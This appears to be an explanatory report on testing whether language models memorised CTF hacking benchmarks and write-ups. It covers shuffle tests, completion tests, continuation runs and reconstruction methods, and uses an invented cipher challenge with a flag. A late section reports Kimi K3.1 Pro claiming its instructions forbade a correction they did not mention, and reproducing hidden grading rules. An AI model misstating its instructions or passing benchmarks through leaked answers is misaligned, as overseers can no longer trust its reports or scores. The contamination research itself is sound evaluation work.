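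Variety within a set can also raise the score of texts the model has not seen. Very diverse unseen datasets scored as high as 60%, because an unrelated example acts like random noise. The same could happen with write-ups, since those about cryptography and web security may have little in common. Both teams recommend comparing several models on the same write-ups, which is probably the most useful comparison. A model that scored much higher than the others would deserve a closer look.

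### The order of a benchmark file

A different test, from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023), checks whether the benchmark itself was in the training data. The order of questions in many benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other unless it trained on the file and memorised which question follows which.

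The tester computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and again after many random shuffles. Then

p = (shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (all shuffles + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version cuts the file into about 50 sections, shuffles the questions within each, and uses a t-test to check whether the published order is more probable on average.

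If the order is arbitrary, the test's false-positive rate is known without comparing against unseen texts, which removes the problem of distribution shift. Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets, most of them with 500 to 1,000 questions. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, the test began to work at around four copies.

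The assumption about order can fail. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in nearly all the models it covered. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If questions about the same paragraph are next to each other in the file, a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having been trained on it. CTF benchmarks may have the same problem if they list challenges by year, category or difficulty. Running the test on a model older than the benchmark would help reveal the problem.

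The test is a poor fit for write-ups because they have no published order. Players post them on separate blogs and repositories, and a crawler stores each page as its own document. CTF benchmarks are not ideal either. Some, such as NYU CTF Bench, keep a separate file for each challenge, and benchmarks of 40 to 200 tasks are small for this method. The test would work best on a single file that lists all the tasks. A positive result would then suggest that the model had trained on that file, including any flags in it, but a negative result would not show whether it had trained on the write-ups.

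## How does a completion test on a partial write-up work?

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the first part of a write-up, lets it continue, and compares the continuation with the withheld part. The test doesn't require token probabilities, and a long, distinctive match can be strong evidence that the model was trained on that particular write-up. But a write-up explains how to solve a puzzle, so a capable model may produce a matching continuation by solving the puzzle itself.

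### Cutting the write-up and generating a continuation

Suppose that another player wrote up "The Keeper's Log", the invented challenge from the start:

> The only file is diary.txt, and its last line is `uvdf{dzeu_kyv_crdg}`. The diary says twice that the tower has 17 steps, so I moved every letter back 17 places with a short script:
>
> ```
> with open("diary.txt") as f:
>     soggy = f.read().splitlines()[-1]
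> ```
>
> My first attempt shifted the brackets aswell and printed garbage. The second printed demo{mind_the_lamp}, and the site accepted it as submission 9e41c07ab2d85f36.

The tester splits text from the write-up into a prefix, which goes into the prompt, and a suffix, which is withheld. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 tokens for each part in its main experiments. Other researchers have used prefixes of up to 500 tokens. A longer prefix provides more context for recall but also reveals more of the solution. It is best to cut at the end of a sentence or a line of code and to check that the suffix doesn't repeat anything from the prefix.

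The simplest way to generate the continuation is greedy decoding, in which the model always adds the most probable next token. It needs only one run, but it can miss memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 50-token suffix from the training data of a Pythia model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the model chose another and its output diverged from the text. When the model instead drew each token at random from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

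If each sample has a chance *q* of reproducing the suffix, the number of samples needed to see it at least once with probability *P* is

*n* ≥ log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *q*).

If a single sample has probability *q* = 0.162 of reproducing the text, 14 samples give a 90% chance that at least one does. Sampling many times therefore finds more memorised text, but it also makes a model that never saw the write-up more likely to match it by luck or skill.

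### Comparing the continuation with the withheld text

An exact match is easy to interpret, but a single changed comma prevents one. Liu and colleagues also use a looser measure based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

In some experiments, a similarity above 90% counts as a success. This threshold allows small errors, but a continuation that starts with an extra paragraph can score low even if it then reproduces the whole suffix.

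Other measures look for shared pieces. Suppose that the withheld text is "I shifted the brackets as well so the first try failed", and the model writes "The first try failed because I shifted the brackets as well". Both have 11 words. Ignoring capitals, the measures give very different results:

| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Are the texts identical? | No |
| Longest shared substring | Longest unbroken run of shared words | 6 words |
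| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed, relative to the texts' lengths | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| N-gram coverage | Share of withheld words inside a shared run of at least three words | 10/11 = 0.91 |

An n-gram is a run of *n* words or tokens. Coverage is high here because it doesn't depend on the order of the two halves, while ROUGE-L counts only one half.

The longest shared substring measures only one run, so a single changed word in the middle can halve it. It also tends to be longer for longer texts. ROUGE-L handles small insertions well, but it also counts scattered common words, and two unrelated scripts share plenty of brackets and keywords. Coverage avoids most of that by counting only longer runs, though unrelated scripts can also share long runs of standard code.

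A measure based on meaning is even less suitable. BLEURT, a trained model that rates how well one text conveys the meaning of another, can give a high score to a correct solution in completely different words, which a tester working with write-ups needs to exclude. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of leaked benchmark questions, accepts a coding answer only if it matches the published code apart from capitals and spacing, and rejects different code that does the same job. This misses solutions that the model remembers but paraphrases, but it prevents a tester from mistaking ordinary skill for recall.

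With many samples, the tester also has to combine the scores. Hallinan and colleagues favour taking the best one, reasoning that a model is unlikely to reproduce an unseen text accurately. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia article but much less safe for an exploit script, because one of 50 attempts may well contain the usual code. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of a lucky attempt, but it can hide a single striking match.

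### Naming the source in the prompt

A model may reproduce a text only when the prompt says where the text comes from. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) therefore uses a "guided instruction", which gives the first part of a benchmark example, names the dataset and split (such as the test set), and asks the model to finish the example exactly as it appears there. A second prompt, the "general instruction", asks for a completion without naming the dataset.

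They try both prompts on ten randomly chosen examples from each section of a dataset, with settings that make the model's output as repeatable as possible. Their first rule compares the two prompts' average overlap with the original text, measured by ROUGE-L or BLEURT. If the guided prompt scores significantly higher, they conclude that the model trained on that section. They test significance with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results to see how much the averages vary by chance. Their second rule uses only the guided prompt. GPT-4 compares each completion with the original, and one exact match or two near-exact matches count as contamination.

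Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain a higher score with the guided prompt, because the guided and general prompts differ only in whether they name the dataset. Their own example makes this doubtful, because a model might produce the right answer just by knowing the dataset's format. The example comes from WNLI, where the second sentence of each pair typically repeats part of the first with a noun in place of a pronoun. The first sentence describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." The prompt also specifies that the second sentence follows from the first. With the guided prompt, GPT-4 produced the original answer, "The cat waited at the top." With the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat and the dog.

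A model could have produced the same answer from WNLI's format alone. The prompts also differ in that only the guided one asks for an exact match.

A guided prompt for the invented write-up might name the challenge, the competition and the player, and ask the model for the rest of the text as published. These names could help even a model that had never seen the write-up, by suggesting the flag format or the tools players usually use. A fairer comparison would use the same instruction with plausible false names in place of the true ones. If the model reproduces the player's wording only with the true names, it has probably learned to connect that wording with the source.

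The rule that accepts two near-exact matches is risky for write-ups. Two players who solve a simple challenge in the usual way can write nearly the same script, and a model that solves it could too.

### Completing the write-up by solving the challenge

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* argues that when a completion test's prompt contains part of a question, a correct ending can have explanations other than training on that question. A continuation run removes much of this problem because its prompt contains none of the target text. A test on a partial write-up can't avoid it, because the first half of a good write-up prepares the reader for the second. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much of the withheld text a model could derive from the prompt and general knowledge.

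| Kind of target | Example from the invented write-up | How a model could produce it without training on the write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Standard code | `with open("diary.txt") as f:` | Many Python scripts open a file this way |
| Next logical step | Moving the letters back 17 places | The scrambled line and the 17 steps suggest it |
| Computable value | `demo{mind_the_lamp}` | By applying the shift to the scrambled line |
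| Arbitrary detail | `soggy`, "aswell", the shifted brackets, the submission number | By imitation or luck |

Reproducing standard code is the weakest evidence that a model was trained on a write-up, even when the match is long. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for training documents where a small OLMo 2 model could reproduce tokens 26 to 50 when given the first 25. Many of the successes were software licences and other widely copied boilerplate.

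Some text is predictable even without copies elsewhere. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) call it "reconstruction" when a model extends a pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a list of rising numbers. They found it more often in code than in ordinary prose. In a write-up, a memory listing whose addresses rise by 16 on each line would be easy to complete this way.

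Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can complete passages that were removed from its training data. They took out passages that an existing model could complete, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. When they searched the data for a few of these passages, they found near-copies that the removal had missed. After stricter removal, more of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. For a CTF score, only the near-copies matter, because they can contain the solution.

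The next logical step and the computable value are harder to interpret, because a model gets better at producing them as it gets better at hacking. If a newer model completes more write-ups than an older one, it may have trained on more of them, or it may just be better at solving the challenges. A count of correct solutions can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

Arbitrary details are much better targets because solving the challenge doesn't require them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a model that reproduced a published programming problem, including the typo "examble", which doesn't follow from anything in the problem.

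Some personal details are easier to guess than others. Many players name a variable `key` or `result`, but very few would choose `soggy`. "Aswell" is a common mistake, and a model may imitate it if it already appears in the prefix. A capable model might also guess a false start if there are only a few natural mistakes to make. The tester should therefore list the details before running the test, leave out any that appear in the prompt, and give the most weight to those with many equally plausible alternatives.

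### One write-up cut in two places

Suppose the tester first cuts the invented write-up after "with a short script:". The next line is `with open("diary.txt") as f:`, and the file's name already appears in the prompt. If a capable model with no knowledge of the write-up produces exactly this line in one sample out of five, its chance of producing the line at least once in 20 samples is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If training on the write-up raised the chance to 30% per sample, a match in a single sample would be only 1.5 times as likely from a trained model, which is hardly any evidence of training.

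The tester then cuts the same write-up after "accepted it as submission". The withheld string has 16 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values. If the site generated it at random, the chance of guessing it is

16⁻¹⁶ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰,

or about one in 18 billion billion. Even a million samples would give a chance of only about 5 in 100 trillion. The first eight digits alone would be a one-in-4.3-billion guess, so a partial match can be convincing too.

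Even a model that trained on the write-up will usually fail this test. But if it reproduces the string in just one sample out of 1,000, a match in a single sample is still about 18 million billion times as likely from that model as from one that had to guess. A match on the random string is therefore almost conclusive, though much rarer than a match on the common line of code, which is weak evidence.

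This calculation holds only if the string is random and absent from the prompt. Some websites build submission numbers from the date or a counter, which makes them easier to predict.

Most arbitrary details fall between these two extremes. Nobody can calculate the exact chance that a model would invent the sentence about the shifted brackets, so the tester needs controls.

### Controls for skill and outside help

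Write-ups published after the training cut-off show how often the model matches text it can't have seen. The tester cuts them in the same way as the older ones, uses the same number of samples, and scores the same kinds of detail. If the model matches the code equally often in old and new write-ups, solving or guessing is enough to explain the matches. The two groups need challenges of similar difficulty, because if the newer ones are harder, the model will solve fewer of them and the older write-ups will look memorised. This distribution shift matters much less for random strings.

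A second write-up of the same challenge by another author helps the tester distinguish a model that reproduces a write-up's wording from one that gives only the solution. Both accounts of "The Keeper's Log" contain the 17-place shift and the flag, so a continuation with only those would fit either one. A continuation with the variable `soggy` would fit only the second. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) similarly compare a model's output with the true suffix and with suffixes from other texts. For write-ups, the strictest comparison is with other players' endings for the same challenge. The tester should check that neither player copied from the other.

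The tester can also change a detail in the prompt so that the published solution is no longer correct. In the invented example, the tower could have 11 steps instead of 17, with the last line changed to `opxz{xtyo_esp_wlxa}`. A model that solves the altered challenge will move the letters back 11 places. A model that still writes 17 is probably following a memorized text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a similar check by Schaeffer and Räuker on the Kimi K3.1 model. The model had stated hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions, and kept applying such a rule after the researchers edited the task to contradict it. Adapting to the change doesn't rule out training on the write-up, because a model may have memorized the original and still follow the new details.

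Web search and other tools need to be off, because a model with web access may find the write-up during the test, and one with a code interpreter can compute values it could not work out unaided. The tester should use a separate conversation for each attempt, in case earlier prompts contain part of the answer. Memory across conversations, which some commercial products keep, also needs to be off.

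Sending write-ups to a commercial service carries a longer-term risk. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) warn in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that companies may use customers' inputs to improve their models, which can put test material into later training data. A completion test exposes less material than a likelihood test because the tester sends only the prefix instead of the whole write-up.

### Why a model may not reproduce what it has memorised

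A model can fail a completion test because it refuses to answer. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an earlier test in which the tester tells a chatbot to print the first examples of a dataset. In all 14 cases, GPT-4 described the dataset or its format without printing the examples, probably because of safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. A CTF write-up can also trigger safeguards against helping with hacking. The tester should record a refusal as a missing result, since it doesn't show whether the model could have continued the text.

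Chat training can hide memorised text even when the model doesn't refuse. A chat model may summarise a partial write-up or explain the solution instead of continuing the text. It may also correct "aswell" or replace `soggy` with a more sensible name. These changes remove the details that would be the best evidence. Testing the base model is usually better if the developer has released it, although this will miss anything added in later training.

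A length limit can end a completion before it reaches the telling detail. Golchin and Surdeanu capped completions at 500 tokens, which was ample for their short examples, but in a long write-up the detail might come 800 tokens after the cut. The model may also stop early because it produces an end-of-text marker or a string that the testing software treats as the end of an answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* switched off both kinds of stopping in its continuation runs. Allowing more text often isn't enough, because one wrong early token can lead the model away from the original. The tester can instead make several cuts, each just before a distinctive detail, and count all of them as attempts when estimating the chance of a lucky match.

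Even a careful completion test may miss information that the model has retained. Yin and colleagues gave models extra training that rewarded them for reconstructing the tested texts, and this generally revealed more about which texts were in the original training data than sampling alone did. This method requires access to the model's parameters or a suitable training service, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

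Sainz and colleagues speculate that a model may gain no advantage from training on a benchmark it has not memorised. This seems especially doubtful for write-ups, because a model could lose all of the player's wording and still retain the fact that the number of steps is the key.

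## How much do completion tests reveal?

Guided prompting, in which the tester names the source and asks the model to finish the text, had an average AUC of 0.49 on OLMO-DETECT, no better than guessing. In a different completion test, though, one model wrote out 96.3% of a programming benchmark's problems with their published solutions, without seeing those problems in the prompt. Models memorise few of their training texts word for word, so completion tests miss most of them. But when a model does produce a long exact match, there are few explanations other than training on that text.

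### Letting a model write past its answer

Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved questions followed by the one it has to answer. Software then cuts off anything the model writes after its answer. Without this cutoff, a base model normally goes on to make up more questions in the same format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* removed the cutoff for four base models, let them write until they reached a limit of between 256 and 4,096 tokens, and checked whether any of the extra questions were real ones from elsewhere in the test set.

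They did this for 20 benchmarks, counting a leak only when the model wrote the complete question, all of its options or accompanying text, and the published answer together in one item. The match had to be exact, except for capitalization, spacing and the order of the options. The researchers excluded the current question and the solved examples because both were in the prompt.

The table shows the share of each test set that leaked. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, OpenBookQA has 500 school science questions, and GPQA-Main has 448 graduate-level science questions.

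| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

In one run, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote 15 more questions in the order of the test set. Fourteen of them matched completely. The order alone suggests that ERNIE trained on a document that listed the questions that way. The shuffling test by Oren and colleagues also uses order as evidence. ERNIE's output doesn't show whether Baidu included the document on purpose or collected it in a web crawl.

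A low percentage is harder to interpret. The limit was 256 tokens for MMLU, enough for only a few questions, and 4,096 for GPQA-Main, so the MMLU figures may be too low. The researchers warn that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data were clean.

### When the matching rule goes wrong

HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but more thorough tests, and its published solutions can differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE reproduced the problem text for 98.8% of HumanEval+ but matched the published solution for only 6.1%. It had probably memorised HumanEval's solutions instead. A tester who compared the output only with the HumanEval+ solutions would have greatly underestimated the contamination. The same could happen with write-ups if the model reproduces one player's account and the tester compares it with another's.

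WinoGrande has the opposite problem. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one sentence, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the model has to work out which of them always gets the easier cases. The other sentence replaces "easier" with "harder". A model with one sentence in its prompt can write the other by changing that word, and can infer the answer. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two that leaked little elsewhere. The researchers say that these matches are not evidence of contamination. A series of CTF challenges that share most of a description could cause similar false matches.

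### The Anti-Hack score

To see how much of a benchmark score might depend on leaked items, the researchers recalculated it with every leaked item marked wrong:

Anti-Hack score = points earned on items that did not leak / number of all items.

They deducted the points from scores on ordinary test runs and used the continuation runs only to find the leaks. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. The false matches on WinoGrande also counted as leaks and lowered each model's average by about half a point. That is more than a third of the total loss for DeepSeek and Hy3, so contamination probably affected those two models' scores less than the Anti-Hack averages suggest.

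The Anti-Hack score assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item without having seen it, which is far too pessimistic for an easy benchmark. The published percentages make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on leaked items and on the rest:

| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Correct on leaked items | Correct on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 99% | about 97% |
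| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 92% | about 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | about 76% | about 50% |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the other 73 questions as on the 427 that leaked. Either it could answer most of the questions without having memorised them, or it had also memorised many that the test didn't detect. Its Anti-Hack score of 14.2% is therefore a poor estimate of what it would score on new questions. The gap between leaked and other questions is large on GPQA-Main, which is better evidence that memorisation raised the score. ERNIE's 50% on the other questions there is close to the other three models' scores on the whole benchmark, which range from 47.5% to 50.9%. But the leaked questions might have been easier, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much memorisation helped.

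For a CTF benchmark, a tester could report the ordinary score, the Anti-Hack score, and separate success rates for challenges with and without a detected leak. With only 40 challenges, as in Cybench, the two success rates would be very uncertain.

### Why a test can miss almost everything and still be right

The AUC measures how well a test separates all members from all non-members, so it gives little credit to a test that is certain about a few texts and has no information about the rest. Suppose that a completion test finds a share *r* of the members, never flags a non-member, and gives every other text the same score. If ties count as half, as is usual, then

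AUC = *r* + (1 − *r*) / 2 = 0.5 + *r* / 2.

A test that flags 20 of 1,000 members and none of 1,000 non-members has an AUC of only 0.51 because it misses 98% of the members, even though all its positive results are correct. In practice, completions of unmemorised texts also overlap with the originals by chance, which can move the AUC slightly above or below 0.5.

Most of the texts in OLMO-DETECT appeared only a few times in training, so a model probably can't recite many of them. Questions from popular benchmarks, by contrast, are short and may have appeared in the training data many times, in repositories, papers and collections of test questions.

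The researchers also started a continuation run from each benchmark question and compared everything the model wrote with the entire test set. A model that had memorised the file therefore had hundreds of chances to reproduce any one item.

### Adapting a continuation run to write-ups

None of the 20 benchmarks consists of CTF challenges, so these results are not evidence about CTF scores. But a tester could use the same method on a base model.

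A completion test would be easiest to run on a benchmark's own files. The tester could put several challenge records from NYU CTF Bench in the prompt and let the model generate more. Because the records have no fixed order, the tester would need to compare the output with every record that isn't in the prompt. A matching description would suggest that the model had trained on the challenge. If the output also included the correct flag, and the flag is hard to guess, that would suggest the model had trained on the answer too.

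A tester could prompt the model with two or three complete write-ups from the same competition, preferably by the same player, and let it continue without supplying a new heading. Since players publish write-ups separately, the tester should try several selections in different orders and compare the output with all the withheld write-ups from that competition. If a player instead posted a whole competition on one page, keeping the page's order gives the model a better chance of reproducing the rest.

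The matching rule also has to change, because even a model that has memorised much of a 1,000-word write-up will rarely reproduce it without an error. The tester could instead require an unbroken run of, say, 50 tokens of the player's own prose, or a particular combination of arbitrary details. The run should be long enough that write-ups published after the training cut-off never produce a match.

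Suppose the player who named a variable `soggy` also wrote up two other puzzles from the invented competition. The tester gives the model those two write-ups, and the model continues with an account of "The Keeper's Log" that contains the variable `soggy` and the failed attempt that shifted the brackets. Before counting this as recall, the tester has to check that the two write-ups don't mention that puzzle or use the same variable name.

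A test like this would probably find even less than the benchmark runs did. The prompt doesn't identify which write-up to continue, and the model can easily make up a plausible new challenge. Adding the target's title would make recall more likely, but the title is part of the write-up and may contain a clue. A match would still be useful if it contained details that the title couldn't suggest.

### Scoring partial overlap

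Some researchers have tried to detect more members by scoring partial overlap instead of requiring an exact match. Hallinan and colleagues sample many continuations of a short prefix and score them by n-gram coverage. The results tended to improve with more samples, which makes the test adjustable, but more samples also take more compute.

On WikiMIA, which compares older Wikipedia pages with newer ones, the coverage score had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64 for three versions of GPT-3.5. Another method, which asks the model to pick the original passage out from paraphrases, reached only 0.54 to 0.55 on the same models. But the date difference between members and non-members could account for some or all of this result. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used such sets because few others exist for closed models. They also chose the settings on a small validation set before testing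 the rest. To do the same, a tester would need some write-ups already known to be in or out of the training data.

The researchers found that newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o were harder to test this way. They suggest this is because privacy protections have improved. Chat training, which can hide memorised text, could also explain the result.

### Training a model to reconstruct the text

Active reconstruction, the extra training that Yin and colleagues use to bring out memorised text, works as follows:

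1. Give the model a prefix and sample several continuations.
2. Compare each continuation with the true suffix and with suffixes from other texts.
3. Reward the model according to its closest match, and update its parameters.
4. After a number of rounds, sample new continuations and score their similarity to the true suffix.

The idea is that rewards bring out text the model already knows more than they teach it new text, so members should become easier to reconstruct than non-members. The suffixes from other texts limit how much the model can learn about the right answer from the reward. If the tester rewarded only the true suffix, the model might learn it during the test even if it had never seen it before.

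A second version, ADRA+, starts with a likelihood score such as Min-K%. For a text that looks like a member, it gives more weight to the true suffix:

reward = *p* × best match among all suffixes + (1 − *p*) × best match among the other texts' suffixes,

where *p* is higher for texts that the likelihood score marks as probable members. A high ADRA+ score therefore isn't independent confirmation of a high likelihood score, because the likelihood score influenced the training.

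The table gives AUCs for three sets of texts from pre-training. "Sampling" means scoring the overlap of 32 continuations from the unchanged model.

| Members and model | Non-members | Best likelihood score | Sampling | ADRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Llama 2 7B | Books published after 2023 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Old Wikipedia versions, Qwen2-7B | Later versions of the same articles | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
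| Scientific preprints, OLMo 3 7B | Preprints newer than the training data | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

ADRA+ did best in every row. But the book and preprint tests compare older texts with newer ones, which a classifier that looked only at the words might also separate well. The Wikipedia result is the most relevant to a careful test of write-ups, because its members and non-members cover the same subjects. Its AUC of 0.61 is a real improvement over sampling but too low to settle whether a model was trained on a particular text.

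The test can reach these higher AUCs without the models reciting the texts. On the books, even the best of 32 continuations after ADRA+ training covered about 6% of the withheld n-grams on average, compared with 5% for plain sampling. The test depends on small differences in partial overlap, much as a likelihood test depends on small differences in loss, so it can't provide the near-certainty of a long exact match.

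Active reconstruction may be more useful for write-ups that a developer has rewritten. When Yin and colleagues had another model paraphrase the texts, the AUC of ADRA+ fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 on books and from 0.61 to 0.57 on Wikipedia. This is encouraging for cases like Cyber-Zero, where the models trained on sessions based on the write-ups. But paraphrasing a book doesn't remove its subject, so a date difference could also survive.

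The method was also more accurate on data that the researchers added themselves in later training. They trained a model on the 2021 to 2024 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, and used the 2025 problems as non-members. ADRA+ scored 0.86, compared with 0.73 for sampling and 0.78 for Min-K%++.

### Sampling one word at a time

Yi and Li (2026) present a method called SimMIA in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. At each position in a text, SimMIA gives the model the true text up to that point and samples only the next word, up to 100 times. This keeps a wrong word from affecting the samples at later positions.

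In the simpler version, a word's score *s* is the share of samples that match it, with a small adjustment to avoid zeros. If 20 of 100 samples after "My first attempt shifted the" are "brackets", the score is about 0.2. The main version also gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. Yi and Li then repeat the process with several unseen texts in front of the passage and compute

SimMIA = −mean of [*s*(word with the unseen texts in front) / *s*(word without them)].

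A score closer to zero is evidence of training. If the unseen texts lower the probability of "brackets" from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio for that word is 0.5. The assumption, similar to the one in CoDeC, is that unrelated text disrupts the model's predictions more on memorised passages than on unfamiliar ones.

This makes SimMIA closer to a likelihood test than to an ordinary completion test. It estimates the probability of each word by repeated sampling, so it can work on a model that returns only text. When Yi and Li replaced word-by-word sampling with whole continuations from the middle of the passage, the AUC on 128-word Wikipedia passages fell from 0.73 to 0.48. This is another sign that whole continuations are a poor general classifier, even on a test set with a large date difference.

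The choice of non-members greatly affects the results. On general web pages from the Pile, SimMIA's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.57 across four model sizes. Its AUC averaged about 0.70 over seven kinds of text, but that average was measured with low-overlap non-members, which Duan and colleagues had found to inflate AUCs.

Yi and Li's highest figures for commercial models come from WikiMIA-25, a new set of Wikipedia passages. The members describe events from 2015 and 2016, and the non-members events from March to September 2025. The simpler version of SimMIA reached an AUC of 0.90 on GPT-5-Chat, 0.81 on Claude-4.5-Haiku and 0.77 on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Because more than eight years separate the two groups, a classifier that never queried the model might distinguish them just as well. These results therefore don't show that newer models are easier to test than the OpenAI models Hallinan and colleagues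 examined.

The unseen texts in the prompt may add to the date effect. If they describe events from 2025, they could help a model predict another passage from 2025 more than one from 2015, whether or not it was trained on either. SimMIA would then mark the older passage as a member. Yi and Li found that the unseen texts worked better when they resembled the tested passage. On 32-word passages, the AUC was 0.78 with the most similar texts and 0.58 with the least similar. A tester using SimMIA on write-ups should choose unseen texts that are about equally similar to the older and newer write-ups.

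SimMIA would require a lot of sampling for long write-ups. Taking ten samples per word, both with and without the unseen texts, means generating about 10,000 words for a 500-word write-up. The tester would also have to send nearly the entire write-up to the company that runs the model. Partial credit for similar words is unsuitable for addresses and variable names, because one that is almost right is still wrong. Yi and Li made the same exception for numbers in mathematics problems and required an exact match.

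### Hidden rules in an agent's reasoning

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, rarely continues a benchmark file. It can still reveal what it trained on by stating something that isn't in its instructions and that it hasn't found while working. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for this in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The agent never sees the tests that check its results.

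One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but specifies no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included a range for each part, and the hidden test checked for the same four ranges. Choral music has conventional ranges that a model could know from textbooks, which weakens this example.

The researchers counted the tasks on which a model stated at least one such rule, with one attempt per task:

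| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

If both models were equally prone to state such rules while solving, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Prompting a model to list its instructions produced many more cases, but it also encourages the model to make up likely rules, so the counts while solving are better evidence of recall.

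The judge was another language model, and it may have counted sensible guesses as hidden rules. A more capable agent could also make more correct guesses, which would favour K3.1 Pro over its predecessor. The evidence is strongest when an agent follows an unstated rule against its own reasoning. In a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction that seemed physically justified but left it out, claiming that its instructions prohibited it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the resulting answer fell within the range the hidden test accepted.

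These counts come from a replication. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the original report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which had not been peer-reviewed, found hidden rules in 23.3% of K3.1's attempts and none of K3's. Both studies found a higher rate for K3.1, but the original counts attempts and the replication counts tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

The replication also covered MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are less specific evidence than a hidden rule, because the changed tasks may be harder. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark's style without training it on the test items.

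Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. If the difference between the two reflects recall, the hidden rules were probably in the later training data. A completion test on K3's base model could not detect this.

A comparable sign in a CTF agent would be using a fact from a write-up before finding it in the challenge. In the invented example, the agent might announce a 17-place shift before opening the diary. The Terminal-Bench result doesn't show that K3.1 Pro would do this on real CTF challenges. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the practice tasks used to develop the model. If so, K3.1 Pro may have seen fewer write-ups than other models, though it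 could still have retained some from K3's earlier training.

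## What has been found for CTF benchmarks?

There may be no published study that runs a likelihood test or a completion test on CTF write-ups. The nearest evidence comes from asking models for flags, renaming challenges, examining agents' logs, and comparing old competitions with live ones. Together, these results make it likely that some models have memorised a few flags from InterCode-CTF. They are much weaker evidence about write-ups, because a model can learn a flag from a benchmark's public files, and it can learn a method from a write-up without retaining the flag.

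### Asking for flags without the files

Flag recall is when a model states a correct flag without the files needed to work it out. A test for it resembles a completion test, with the challenge description as the prompt and the flag as the withheld text.

Palisade Research ran an early version of this kind of test for *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. Its agent had solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, far more than earlier systems, and the researchers suspected contamination. They had also seen an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo give flags from unrelated tasks when it was stuck. So they told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and allowed it 12 turns. It gave the correct flag for nine tasks.

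Seven of the nine flags took only one or two turns, and the researchers concluded that these tasks were simple. If a description contained the scrambled line from "The Keeper's Log" and the number of steps, a model could work out the flag in its first reply, even if told not to solve anything. The other two flags took more turns, and the agent may have solved part of the task during those turns. So none of the nine flags is clear evidence of memory.

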